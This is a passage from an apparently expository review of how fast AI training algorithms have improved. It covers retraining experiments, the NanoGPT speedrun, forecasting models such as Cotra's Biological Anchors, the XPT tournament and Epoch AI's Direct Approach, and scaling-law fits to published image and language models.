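
$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5\ \text{million}$$

A developer using only 2012 methods would therefore have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 training run to match the leading systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown call this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason. The 25x efficiency gain was measured on small image classifiers that trained on about $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the largest systems of those years mostly played games or processed language and used vastly more compute. If efficiency in those areas had doubled every six months, as in the longer translation comparison,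 the 7.5 million figure would rise to about 1.2 billion.

By their central estimates, better algorithms account for about a fifth of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Including another 100x gain for new capabilities raises that share to nearly two fifths.

### Counting samples or errors instead of operations

Dorner used the same fixed-score approach in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, but counted samples instead of operations. A sample is one step of interaction with the environment, such as a frame of a video game. Samples are easier to collect in a simulation than in the real world, where a robot is slow and can break. Dorner took the numbers from learning curves in published papers rather than training any models.

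On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program's score was the target. For simulated movement tasks, the halving time was 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images. The image-based tasks were only established in 2018, so the fastest rates again come from the shortest period. If the trend on one of them, a simulated walker, continued, a program would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible.

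These rates look similar to the halving times for compute, but a developer can improve sample efficiency by using more compute. One way is to save old samples and train on each many times. Dorner describes an Atari program called Rainbow that needed more than ten times fewer samples after researchers merely retuned it to learn more from each one. The largest increase in compute per sample he cites for such cases is 32-fold. If samples fall tenfold and compute per sample rises 32-fold, total training compute roughly triples, so a gain by Dorner's measure can be a loss by Hernandez and Brown's. Most of the improvements he reviews needed much less extra compute.

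Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, went back much further in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original training took three days on a workstation, and repeating it on his laptop took 90 seconds. He followed the old method as closely as he could, so this 3,000-fold speed-up reflects faster machines and better software.

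He then applied modern techniques to the same 7,291 training images and a network of similar size. Errors on the 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32, while training took almost four times as long. The new version is more accurate but uses more compute, and he could not calculate a halving time without finding out how much compute the 1989 method needs to get down to 32 errors. It might never get there, because the original did not improve much when he trained it for longer. His experiment is a small example of the gains that Hernandez and Brown say they miss.

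Karpathy also observed that several well-known later inventions, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers), matter only in much larger networks. A researcher who tested them on a network this small would conclude that they contributed nothing.

### Retraining GPT-2

OpenAI promised in 2020 to keep tracking efficiency records for images and translation, and it invited outside researchers to submit their own. As of January 2025, it had not updated its list since 1 June 2020. The best recent record of this kind comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in 2024. Entrants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips with fixed data. That loss is about the level of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

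Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimated the operations behind each record with the help of AI coding tools. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips added only a factor of about 1.1. Altogether, the entrants had become roughly 30 times as efficient. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6x a year, which means the compute needed halved about every 17 months. This is close to the AlexNet result. He estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of ten and raise the rate to about 2.2x a year, though he is much less certain of that part.

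Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that training the largest GPT-2 model cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could now beat its score for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5x a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of it, and Gundlach estimates that operations per dollar improved about tenfold by 2024. The remaining 60x, or 1.8x a year, comes from better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips.

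The speedrun has its own weaknesses. Some of its tricks probably work only for small models, and entrants tune heavily for this one target. Its annual rate also depends on the period it is measured over. The whole thirtyfold gain came after the contest began in 2024, and Gundlach's 1.6x a year relies on the assumption that the contest's starting recipe was about as efficient as the one from 2019. Over the roughly two years of the competition, the same gain is about 5.5x a year.

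## The rates that timeline models and forecasters assumed

In her 2020 Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed a much slower rate of algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had just measured. Later forecasters worked from similar evidence and adjusted it differently.

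### How Cotra's model produces a date

Cotra started with the compute it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she spread her probability over six hypotheses based on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime or all animal brains did during evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she compared evolved systems with designed ones and assumed that AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. In her model, the requirement falls each year as methods improve, while the largest affordable training run grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The probability of a transformative model by a given year is the chance that the largest affordable run meets the requirement by then. Her best-guess inputs gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78%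 by 2100, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares them with the results of a forecasting tournament.

For example, under one of the six hypotheses, the requirement was about $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected better methods to reduce it by a factor of 1,000 at most, to $3 \times 10^{31}$. She estimated that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at her 2020 estimate of $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar. Spending and FLOP per dollar each double every 2.5 years in her model, so by 2045 the largest run grows about 65,000-fold, to $2.6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, just short of the reduced requirement. Without any algorithmic progress, the same growth would have to continue for at least another twelve years to reach the original requirement.

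### Why she assumed two to three years

Cotra's halving times describe steady, incremental progress, which she distinguished from breakthroughs that turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. She took two numbers from Hernandez and Brown's paper: 16 months for image recognition and 13 months for mixed integer programming, which she called linear programming.

She knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, Grace's survey, but didn't examine it in detail. Most of it predates the deep learning boom and has little to do with machine learning, and its results are hard to convert into halving times. Instead she relied on Christiano's interpretation of it, which was a halving every 13 to 36 months.

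Cotra then lengthened these halving times, mainly because both sets of results came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. No transformative model existed to work on in this way, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a side effect of work on other systems. She also thought that halving this compute might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

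Cotra gave no formula for the adjustment and wrote that it left "massive room for judgment". She expected many readers to change her numbers, some in the opposite direction. She wrote that of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Hadshar works backwards from the result and guesses that Cotra multiplied a range of 14 to 21 months by about 1.7, which gives 24 to 36 months.

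Cotra set a separate rate, and a separate limit on the total gain, for each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis about the requirement | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest possible gain after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100x |
| Network based on the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000x |
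| Brain-sized network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Computation over all of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000x |

The rates and limits differ because there is less room to reduce a requirement that is already low. The halving times correspond to improvements of about 1.2x to 1.4x per year, compared with 1.7x for the AlexNet series. Over twenty years, ignoring the limits, the requirement would fall about 33,000-fold if it halved every 16 months, about 1,000-fold if it halved every two years, and about 100-fold if it halved every three years.

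At Cotra's full rates, algorithmic progress would reach the model's limits between 2040 and the early 2050s. At 3x a year, the rate in later figures from Epoch AI, it would reach a 100-fold limit by 2024 and a 100,000-fold limit by about 2030. So a forecaster who puts a faster rate into Cotra's model also has to reconsider the limits, or algorithmic progress in the model will soon stop.

### Whether to adjust the measured rate up or down

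Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of a 16-month halving time probably understated progress, because measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score leaves out the ideas that first make a capability possible. Cotra started from the same estimate but assumed slower progress.

Cotra's point about direct optimisation fits the AlexNet series poorly. Researchers competed for the highest accuracy on ImageNet, and hardly anyone was trying to match AlexNet's score with less compute. This is why Hernandez and Brown had to change the training schedule before the later networks showed their full efficiency at that level. The point works better for mixed integer programming, where companies sell solvers on their speed. A direct comparison of the first and last versions of the CPLEX solver also gives a doubling time of 32 months instead of 13, a problem Cotra didn't mention. She had good grounds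 to distrust the faster of her two numbers, but those grounds mostly don't apply to the image figure.

Cotra expected companies to be willing to spend about $100 billion on the compute for one training run by 2040. Halving the compute requirement would then save $50 billion, so although developers can't tune a transformative model before it exists, they would look very hard for savings on whatever precursors they had. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* claims only that algorithms have outpaced hardware on AI tasks with high recent investment, and the precursors of a transformative model would surely attract that kind of investment.

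How much of these savings would carry over is less clear. The Transformer was designed for translation and became the basis of language models in general. But some of the AlexNet gain came from matching the size of the network to an easy target, which doesn't help a developer who wants the most capable model possible.

A numerical example illustrates her argument about separate problems. Suppose a system has two parts that take the same amount of compute to train today, and the requirement halves every 6 months for one and every 36 months for the other. After six years, the first part needs almost no compute and the second still needs a quarter of its original amount. The total has fallen by a factor of about eight, a halving every 24 months, and from then on it can fall only as fast as the slower part. The argument is strong if the parts are separate, but if a single general training method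 produces all the abilities, an improvement to that method reduces the compute needed for every part at once.

Hernandez and Brown's argument applies directly to Cotra's forecast. They thought efficiency improves fastest before anyone has trained a transformative model, and all the progress in her forecast happens in that phase. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, made much the same objection.

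Cotra partly allows for these early gains by giving the hypotheses with enormous compute requirements shorter halving times and higher limits on total improvement. But even her fastest rate is slower than the one measured for image models.

Neither side could measure how much its argument should change the estimate. Cotra moved the central estimate a long way in one direction from roughly 16 months and gave each hypothesis a single rate. Keeping roughly 16 months as the central estimate and allowing a wide range in both directions would have been reasonable.

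### Single values and the 2022 update

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this second choice in 2022. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying the model was overconfident because it treated core variables, including algorithmic efficiency, as "static singular values" instead of distributions that change over time. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

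A fixed rate rules out early dates that a range would allow. If training compute doubles every year, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes 14.5 years with efficiency growing at 1.3x a year, but only 7.7 at 3x. A forecaster who uses only the slower rate will find no chance of reaching the target within ten years, while one who gives the faster rate a 25% probability will find a 25% chance. Cotra used a distribution for the 2020 requirement, so her model still allowed a wide range of dates, but none of that range came from uncertainty about algorithms.

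The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related complaint, also quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", since the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. He didn't mind that she had spent little time on some inputs, which she acknowledged. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but they couldn't learn from this how likely a different rate was.

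In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar buys. Her original estimate used an ageing chip at its public rental price and assumed that training used about a third of the chip's capacity. A newer chip did two to three times as much per dollar, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers had raised utilisation to perhaps 50%. Together these corrections multiply the original estimate by between 6 and 14, and her new estimate was 9.5 times the old one.

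In Cotra's model, compute for the largest run doubles every 15 months, so a 9.5-fold correction brings the date forward by about four years. Most of the ten-year shift therefore probably has other causes. A change in her assumed rate of algorithmic progress is unlikely to be one of them, because Hadshar's comparison uses the 2022 price and still lists Cotra's halving times as 2 to 3.5 years.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

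The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and 89 experts on existential risks, only some of whom specialised in AI. For one question, participants forecast how many times more efficient training for ImageNet classification would be at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2030 than it was for AlexNet.

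About 30 superforecasters answered. From the growth between their median answers for the two dates, Hadshar calculated a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 1.5x a year. This was faster than any of Cotra's rates, although the superforecasters expected hardware prices and spending to change much more slowly than she did. Experts' answers across these questions tended to be closer to Cotra's, but too few AI specialists took part for a separate analysis.

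The forecasters had very little evidence. Hadshar reports that one team extended the AlexNet trend of 44x in seven years and got 382x for 2024 and 9,768x for 2030. The team counted from 2020, although the last network in the series dates from May 2019. Counting from then would have given about 900x for 2024. The team's trend implies growth of about 26x between 2024 and 2030, while the median superforecaster's halving time of 1.6 years implies about 13x. The median superforecaster expected progress to slow, but by much less than Cotra did.

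Teams that expected a slowdown pointed out that nobody had submitted entries to OpenAI's public list of efficiency records. They also noted that researchers had turned to very large models, that users might care more about accuracy than efficiency, and that learning to classify images well must take some minimum amount of compute. However, one team had found newer networks that did well on ImageNet with fewer operations than EfficientNet, which suggested that large unrecorded gains might already exist. Several of these arguments concern whether anyone would keep working on an old benchmark and reporting the results, so the question was a poor guide to progress in training frontier models.

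The uncertainty range is harder to interpret than the median. Hadshar gives 1.5 to 3.4 years as roughly a 90% interval, so the fast end is barely faster than the median of 1.6. The method probably explains this, because it calculates the fast end from the growth between the very high forecasts for 2024 and the very high forecasts for 2030. A forecaster who imagines a burst of progress before 2024 raises both forecasts, so the burst doesn't add to the growth between them. The forecasters may well have thought a much faster rate was possible.

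Hadshar acknowledges problems with using these answers in Cotra's model. The question covered one narrow task over six years, while Cotra needed a rate for transformative AI from 2025 to 2100 and used a separate one for each hypothesis. To check how much this mattered, Hadshar applied the 1.7x adjustment that Cotra seems to have used, which lengthened the median halving time to 2.7 years but hardly changed the model's results.

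Cotra's limits on total gains are a likely explanation. If the limit is 1,000x, progress runs out by about 2036 with a halving time of 1.6 years, and by about 2047 with one of 2.7 years. With the tournament's inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI is around 2090, long after both. The date is so late because hardware prices fall slowly and spending grows slowly, with superforecasters expecting it to double only every 8.4 years.

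Kokotajlo objected that the exercise left out the most important input, the compute requirement, which the tournament's questions did not cover. When he replaced Cotra's distribution for the requirement with one he found reasonable and kept her other inputs, the median was about 2030. Hadshar doubts that the forecasters would have accepted the model. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75% when the organisers asked directly.

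The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on the 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, whose answers had become known. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Even so, the result gives little support for making large adjustments to a trend because of general arguments.

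### Direct Approach and its transfer multiplier

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a successor to Cotra's model that replaces the biological quantities with a scaling law. It uses the law to estimate how much compute would be enough for an AI system to write text, about the length of a scientific paper, that a human judge couldn't reliably distinguish from an expert's. The rest of the model works much like Cotra's, except that most of the inputs are probability distributions.

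The assumed rate of algorithmic progress starts from the estimate in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months. The 80% interval is 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time between about 15 months and just under 5.

The model then multiplies this rate by a second number, which represents how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be than progress in vision. Epoch AI's researchers chose its distribution through an internal poll. The published settings imply a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.24. They therefore made the same kind of adjustment as Cotra and of similar size, since multiplying the rate by 0.66 lengthens the halving time by a factor of 1.5. Unlike her, they left about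 a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would see faster progress than vision. Applied to the central rate, the median multiplier gives

$$0.4 \times 0.66 \approx 0.27 \ \text{orders of magnitude a year}$$

or about 1.8x, a halving time of just under 14 months.

The technical appendix uses a different starting rate, with a mean of 0.55, which appears to be left over from an earlier version of the model. Until the end of July 2023, the model took its rate from another internal poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, and the distribution in the appendix has exactly the same interval. Starting from 0.55, the same adjustment gives a halving time of about 10 months. Published descriptions of the model therefore support halving times of 9, 10 or 14 months, and "the Direct Approach rate" could refer to any of them.

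Epoch AI also limited the total gain, but much more loosely than Cotra did. The median limit in the appendix is about 160,000 times the efficiency of 2023, and the 80% interval runs from under 200 times to about a trillion times. At 1.8x a year, it would take roughly twenty years to reach the median. The limit also came from a poll, and the width of the interval mostly reflects how little is known about how far algorithms can improve.

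With these inputs, the model gives a median date of 2029. Epoch AI says this date assumes that past trends continue and isn't the researchers' overall view.

### Models in which research drives the rate

Cotra, the tournament and the Direct Approach all treat algorithmic progress as a trend that continues by itself, perhaps up to a limit. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes the research that produces this progress. Investment funds research, research improves the algorithms, and better AI systems can then do part of the research, so the rate of progress can rise during the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback to Cotra's framework moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

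Davidson's model nonetheless started with about the same slow rate as Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress in both models at about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed every 32 months. The feedback in Davidson's model changed what might happen only after AI systems could do much of the research.

The AI Futures Model, which a group including Kokotajlo released in December 2025, also derives efficiency gains from research effort. The speed of progress in the model depends on human researchers, the AI systems that help them, and the computing power available for experiments. The group guessed that AI systems would begin to speed up their own development substantially once they could handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months. Such a model does not need a fixed halving time, but it must still reproduce the current rate of progress, so its forecasts depend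 on how accurately researchers have measured that rate.

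## Statistical estimates from published models

Retraining old networks gives clean comparisons, but it takes a lot of work, and researchers have mostly done it for small models at low performance thresholds. The alternative is to use published results. Researchers collect models with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and test score, and fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. If a 2020 model scores better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods.

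### From a fitted curve to a halving time

For language models, Ho and colleagues put effective parameters and effective data into the scaling law in place of the actual numbers $N$ and $D$. This gives

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

where $t = Y - Y_0$ is the number of years since the reference year. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The two yearly terms describe how quickly it falls with the date when size and data stay the same. Effective data grows at the rate $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, and effective parameters at the rate $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$, so their doubling times are

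$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_N = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

The main estimates are $\alpha = 0.068$, $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036$. With these numbers, effective data doubles every 9.2 months and effective parameters only about every 12 years. Adding the two growth rates gives a halving time of about 8.7 months.

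A halving time of this kind converts a year of progress into the extra compute that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. If the fitted exponents are too small, the model underestimates how much extra compute lowers the loss, so a year of progress looks equivalent to far more compute than it really is. Most criticism of these estimates concerns this conversion.

### Image classification

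Erdil and Besiroglu were the first to use the method, on over a hundred image classifiers that developers had tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any paper and excluded later reimplementations and networks designed by automated search. They measured performance by top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's best guess is right.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they used the S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Apart from random error, their formula for accuracy is

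$$P = \sigma(c)\,\sigma(d)$$

$$c = a_0 + a_{\text{year}}(Y-2012) + a_{\text{comp}}\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$d = b_0 + b_{\text{year}}(Y-2012) + b_{\text{data}}\ln(\text{images})$$

Here $c$ stands for effective compute and $d$ for effective data. The halving time is $\ln 2 \times a_{\text{comp}}/a_{\text{year}}$. With estimates of 0.154 for $a_{\text{comp}}$ and 0.159 for $a_{\text{year}}$, that is 0.67 years, or about 8 months. To estimate the uncertainty, the formula was refitted to random samples drawn with replacement from the original dataset. The average halving time across these fits was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to a central estimate of 2.5x progress per year, with an interval from 1.4x to more than 10x.

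Nearly all of this progress seemed to save compute rather than data. Better methods multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 a year and effective data by about 1.5, though the interval for data included no progress. Because the formula is not linear, these rates don't show how much each kind of progress improved accuracy, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that using Shapley values. This method changes the inputs one at a time from their old values to their new ones, in every possible order, and averages the improvement from each input. By this measure, compute-saving methods contributed 4 to 11 times as much as data-saving ones. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a summary of the work, attributes roughly 45% of all progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

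The result on data is the weakest because the sample was too small to determine how dataset size affects accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore had to add prior assumptions that pulled the coefficients towards zero. Without these assumptions, about 5% of the random samples gave unrealistic values.

### Easy and hard thresholds

The main reason for fitting a formula was to avoid choosing a performance threshold. The made-up numbers below, which compare an old method with one invented four years later, show the problem with choosing one.

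| Accuracy required | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 2x | 48 months |
| 70% | 1,000 | 200 | 5x | 21 months |
| 80% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000x | 5 months |

Suppose the largest affordable training run grew from 100 units of compute to 1,000 over the same four years. The new algorithm would then look unimportant or decisive depending on the target. The old method could reach 60% with plenty of compute to spare, but it would need a thousand times the largest budget to reach 80%.

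Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how the halving time in their own fitted model varies with the accuracy threshold. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 at 80% and 5.4 at 84%. At 88% it was 0.67 months, or about 20 days, equivalent to roughly 250,000x a year.

That last figure probably comes from a ceiling in the formula: accuracy can't exceed $\sigma(d)$, however much compute a developer uses. They estimate that the ceiling for a network trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million photographs rose from about 86% in 2012 to about 88% by 2022. The compute needed for a score close to the ceiling is almost infinite at first, then falls extremely fast as the ceiling rises. A forecaster who picks a threshold at the limit of what is currently possible may therefore get a very high rate that has little to do with how fast methods are improving.

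Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months instead of 9, but neither explains the gap. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, which should make progress look slow. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%. The second is that old networks run faster when researchers retrain them with modern software libraries. Faster libraries save time but don't change the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. The difference may be chance, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

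Estimates for language models vary by a similar amount. As a rough check on their main method, Ho and colleagues fitted trend lines to models that matched the performance of a particular older model. The halving time was 14.9 months for models matching Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, and 5.9 months for those matching GPT-2. The two performance levels overlap, so most of this gap is probably noise from comparing so few models.

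Researchers who fit a formula don't have to choose a threshold, but they still have to choose a test and a way of scoring it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives context length, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, as an example. Context length grew slowly until about 2022, then rose sharply after FlashAttention, a more efficient way of running part of the Transformer, was invented. Scores for text prediction improved fairly steadily throughout.

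### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues used three standard tests of text prediction: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Developers report results on these tests as perplexity, which equals $e^L$, where $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

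"Algorithmic progress in language models" gathers results for over 400 models from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. They had all the data their formula requires for 231 models. The main analysis includes at most three models from each paper, because some papers report a dozen or more very similar ones.

The formula could let the rate of progress differ between tests, for instance, or let the exponents differ between Transformers and older designs. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which researchers fit a formula to all the models except one, predict the missing score, and repeat this for every model. The version they preferred has separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each test but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three tests. One other version predicted slightly better, with an error of 0.0485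 against 0.0486, but it had two more parameters and gave no single rate of progress.

The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7x progress a year (1.8x to 6.3x). Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Forecasters usually quote these numbers, but they come from the preprint of March 2024. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year, the preferred formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the different formulas gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in these ranges. Over six years, a halving time of 8.4 months reduces the compute requirement about 380-fold, and one of 6.1 months reduces it about 3,600-fold.

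Changes in data and testing also affect the result. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. They also cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data, without increasing the total amount, cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of progress at the average rate. They expect most such differences to act as random noise, and a one-time change cannot explain a steady trend over eleven years. But their formula can't separate better data from better algorithms, so the 8.4-month estimate includes both.

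### Separating the date from the scale

Newer models have better methods, but they also use far more compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two contributions hard to separate. A simplified version of their formula, with compute as the only input, shows how much depends on the separation. Suppose the loss of typical new models falls at a rate $s$ a year, their training compute grows at a rate $g$, and the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power $-\gamma$. More compute then accounts for $\gamma g$ of the yearly fall. The rest must come from better methods, and dividing it by $\gamma$ converts it into growth in efficiency:

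$$r = \frac{s - \gamma g}{\gamma} = \frac{s}{\gamma} - g$$

Let the loss fall by about 11% a year ($s = 0.12$) and compute double every six months ($g = 1.39$), which is the growth in compute that Ho and colleagues cite. The same history then supports very different rates:

| Assumed exponent $\gamma$ | Implied halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5 months | 5.0x |
| 0.05 | 8 months | 2.8x |
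| 0.06 | 14 months | 1.8x |
| 0.07 | 25 months | 1.4x |

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply an exponent of about 0.05. A 20% error in that exponent, in either direction, is enough to produce nearly all of their published interval.

The specification that used compute as its only input is an extreme case. It gave an exponent of 0.004 and halving times of 1 to 5 months. Its developers rightly rejected it, because it predicted scores very badly and treated a model with one parameter and $10^{24}$ tokens of training data as equivalent to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

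Cross-validation is only a limited check on how a formula divides improvement between compute and better methods. The held-out model comes from the same years as the others, when compute rose with date, so a formula can predict its score well even if that division is wrong. A version with no improvement in how efficiently methods use parameters had an error of 0.0487, and one with no improvement in how efficiently they use training data had an error of 0.0493. Both are almost as good as the preferred version. Removing all progress raised the error to about 0.063, which supports some effect of date. But the results can't show whether better methods reduced the need for parameters or for training data, so the 12-year doubling time for effective parameters means very little.

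### Whether progress was smooth

Both studies assume that efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few models, mostly from the later years, to estimate each year separately. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress was constant by allowing it to change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it. For the other years they tried, between 2016 and 2020, it was usually only slightly faster afterwards. However, their data include few models from before 2017, and they say the test could easily miss a moderate change.

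Algorithmic progress can be uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer, introduced in 2017, matches the performance of older designs with about 7 times less compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), which equals nearly two years of average progress. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months from 2014 to 2023, removing the Transformer's contribution would lengthen the average halving time to about 11 months. Projecting the 8.4-month average over the next six years therefore assumes that an advance of similar importance will occur in that time.

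Assuming smooth growth also implies a total gain that nobody has observed. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, which matches a halving time of 7.5 months (at 8.4 months it would be 7,400x). No comparison in their dataset shows a gain of 10,000x, and later experiments trace most of a gain of this size to a few innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents change over time and found that these changes contributed little. However, about 80% of their models with known training compute used between $4\times10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the largest runs were well above that range by 2023.

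### Differences between laboratories

The formula also implies that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that this assumption could seriously distort the result. He addresses Ho and colleagues' study of language models, not the earlier study of images, but thinks the problem affects almost every estimate from published models.

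He adds a term $\varepsilon$ for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the average for its year:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)+\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to how much data a laboratory uses, it only adds noise. But laboratories decide how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If those with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data. The estimated exponent $\beta$ is then too large, and estimated algorithmic progress is too slow. If those with better methods use less data, the bias is reversed.

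Whitfill finds either direction plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company that can already release the leading model with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a huge one. Academic papers could also push in the second direction, since a small group has little to publish unless its method does unusually well for its size.

His simulations used the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, with a true halving time of about 18 months. The estimated halving time was about 9 months when he set the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of dataset size to −0.5, and about 50 months when he set it to +0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

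The claim that progress could be nine times slower comes from a separate comparison of estimates of $\beta$. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which vary the amount of data but keep the method the same, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Whitfill keeps their yearly term but uses the experimental exponent, which lowers the growth rate of effective data from $0.036/0.04 = 0.9$ to $0.036/0.37 \approx 0.1$. Effective data would then double about every seven years instead of every nine months. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, the compute required would take more than six years to halve, an efficiency gain of about 1.1x a year.

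Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons. It also has an internal problem, because changing the exponent should change the yearly term as well. In the simplified formula he uses, which contains only the data term, the fit has to match the average yearly fall in loss. A larger exponent means that growing datasets explain more of that fall, which leaves less for better methods. If datasets grow at a rate $g$, his equations give a corrected rate of progress of

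$$r = \frac{0.036 + 0.04\,g}{0.37} - g$$

With the full correction, the estimated rate of progress is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. They grew much faster, since Penn Treebank contains about a million words of training text and GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The full correction would mean that training methods had been getting worse, which is implausible, so differences between laboratories can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

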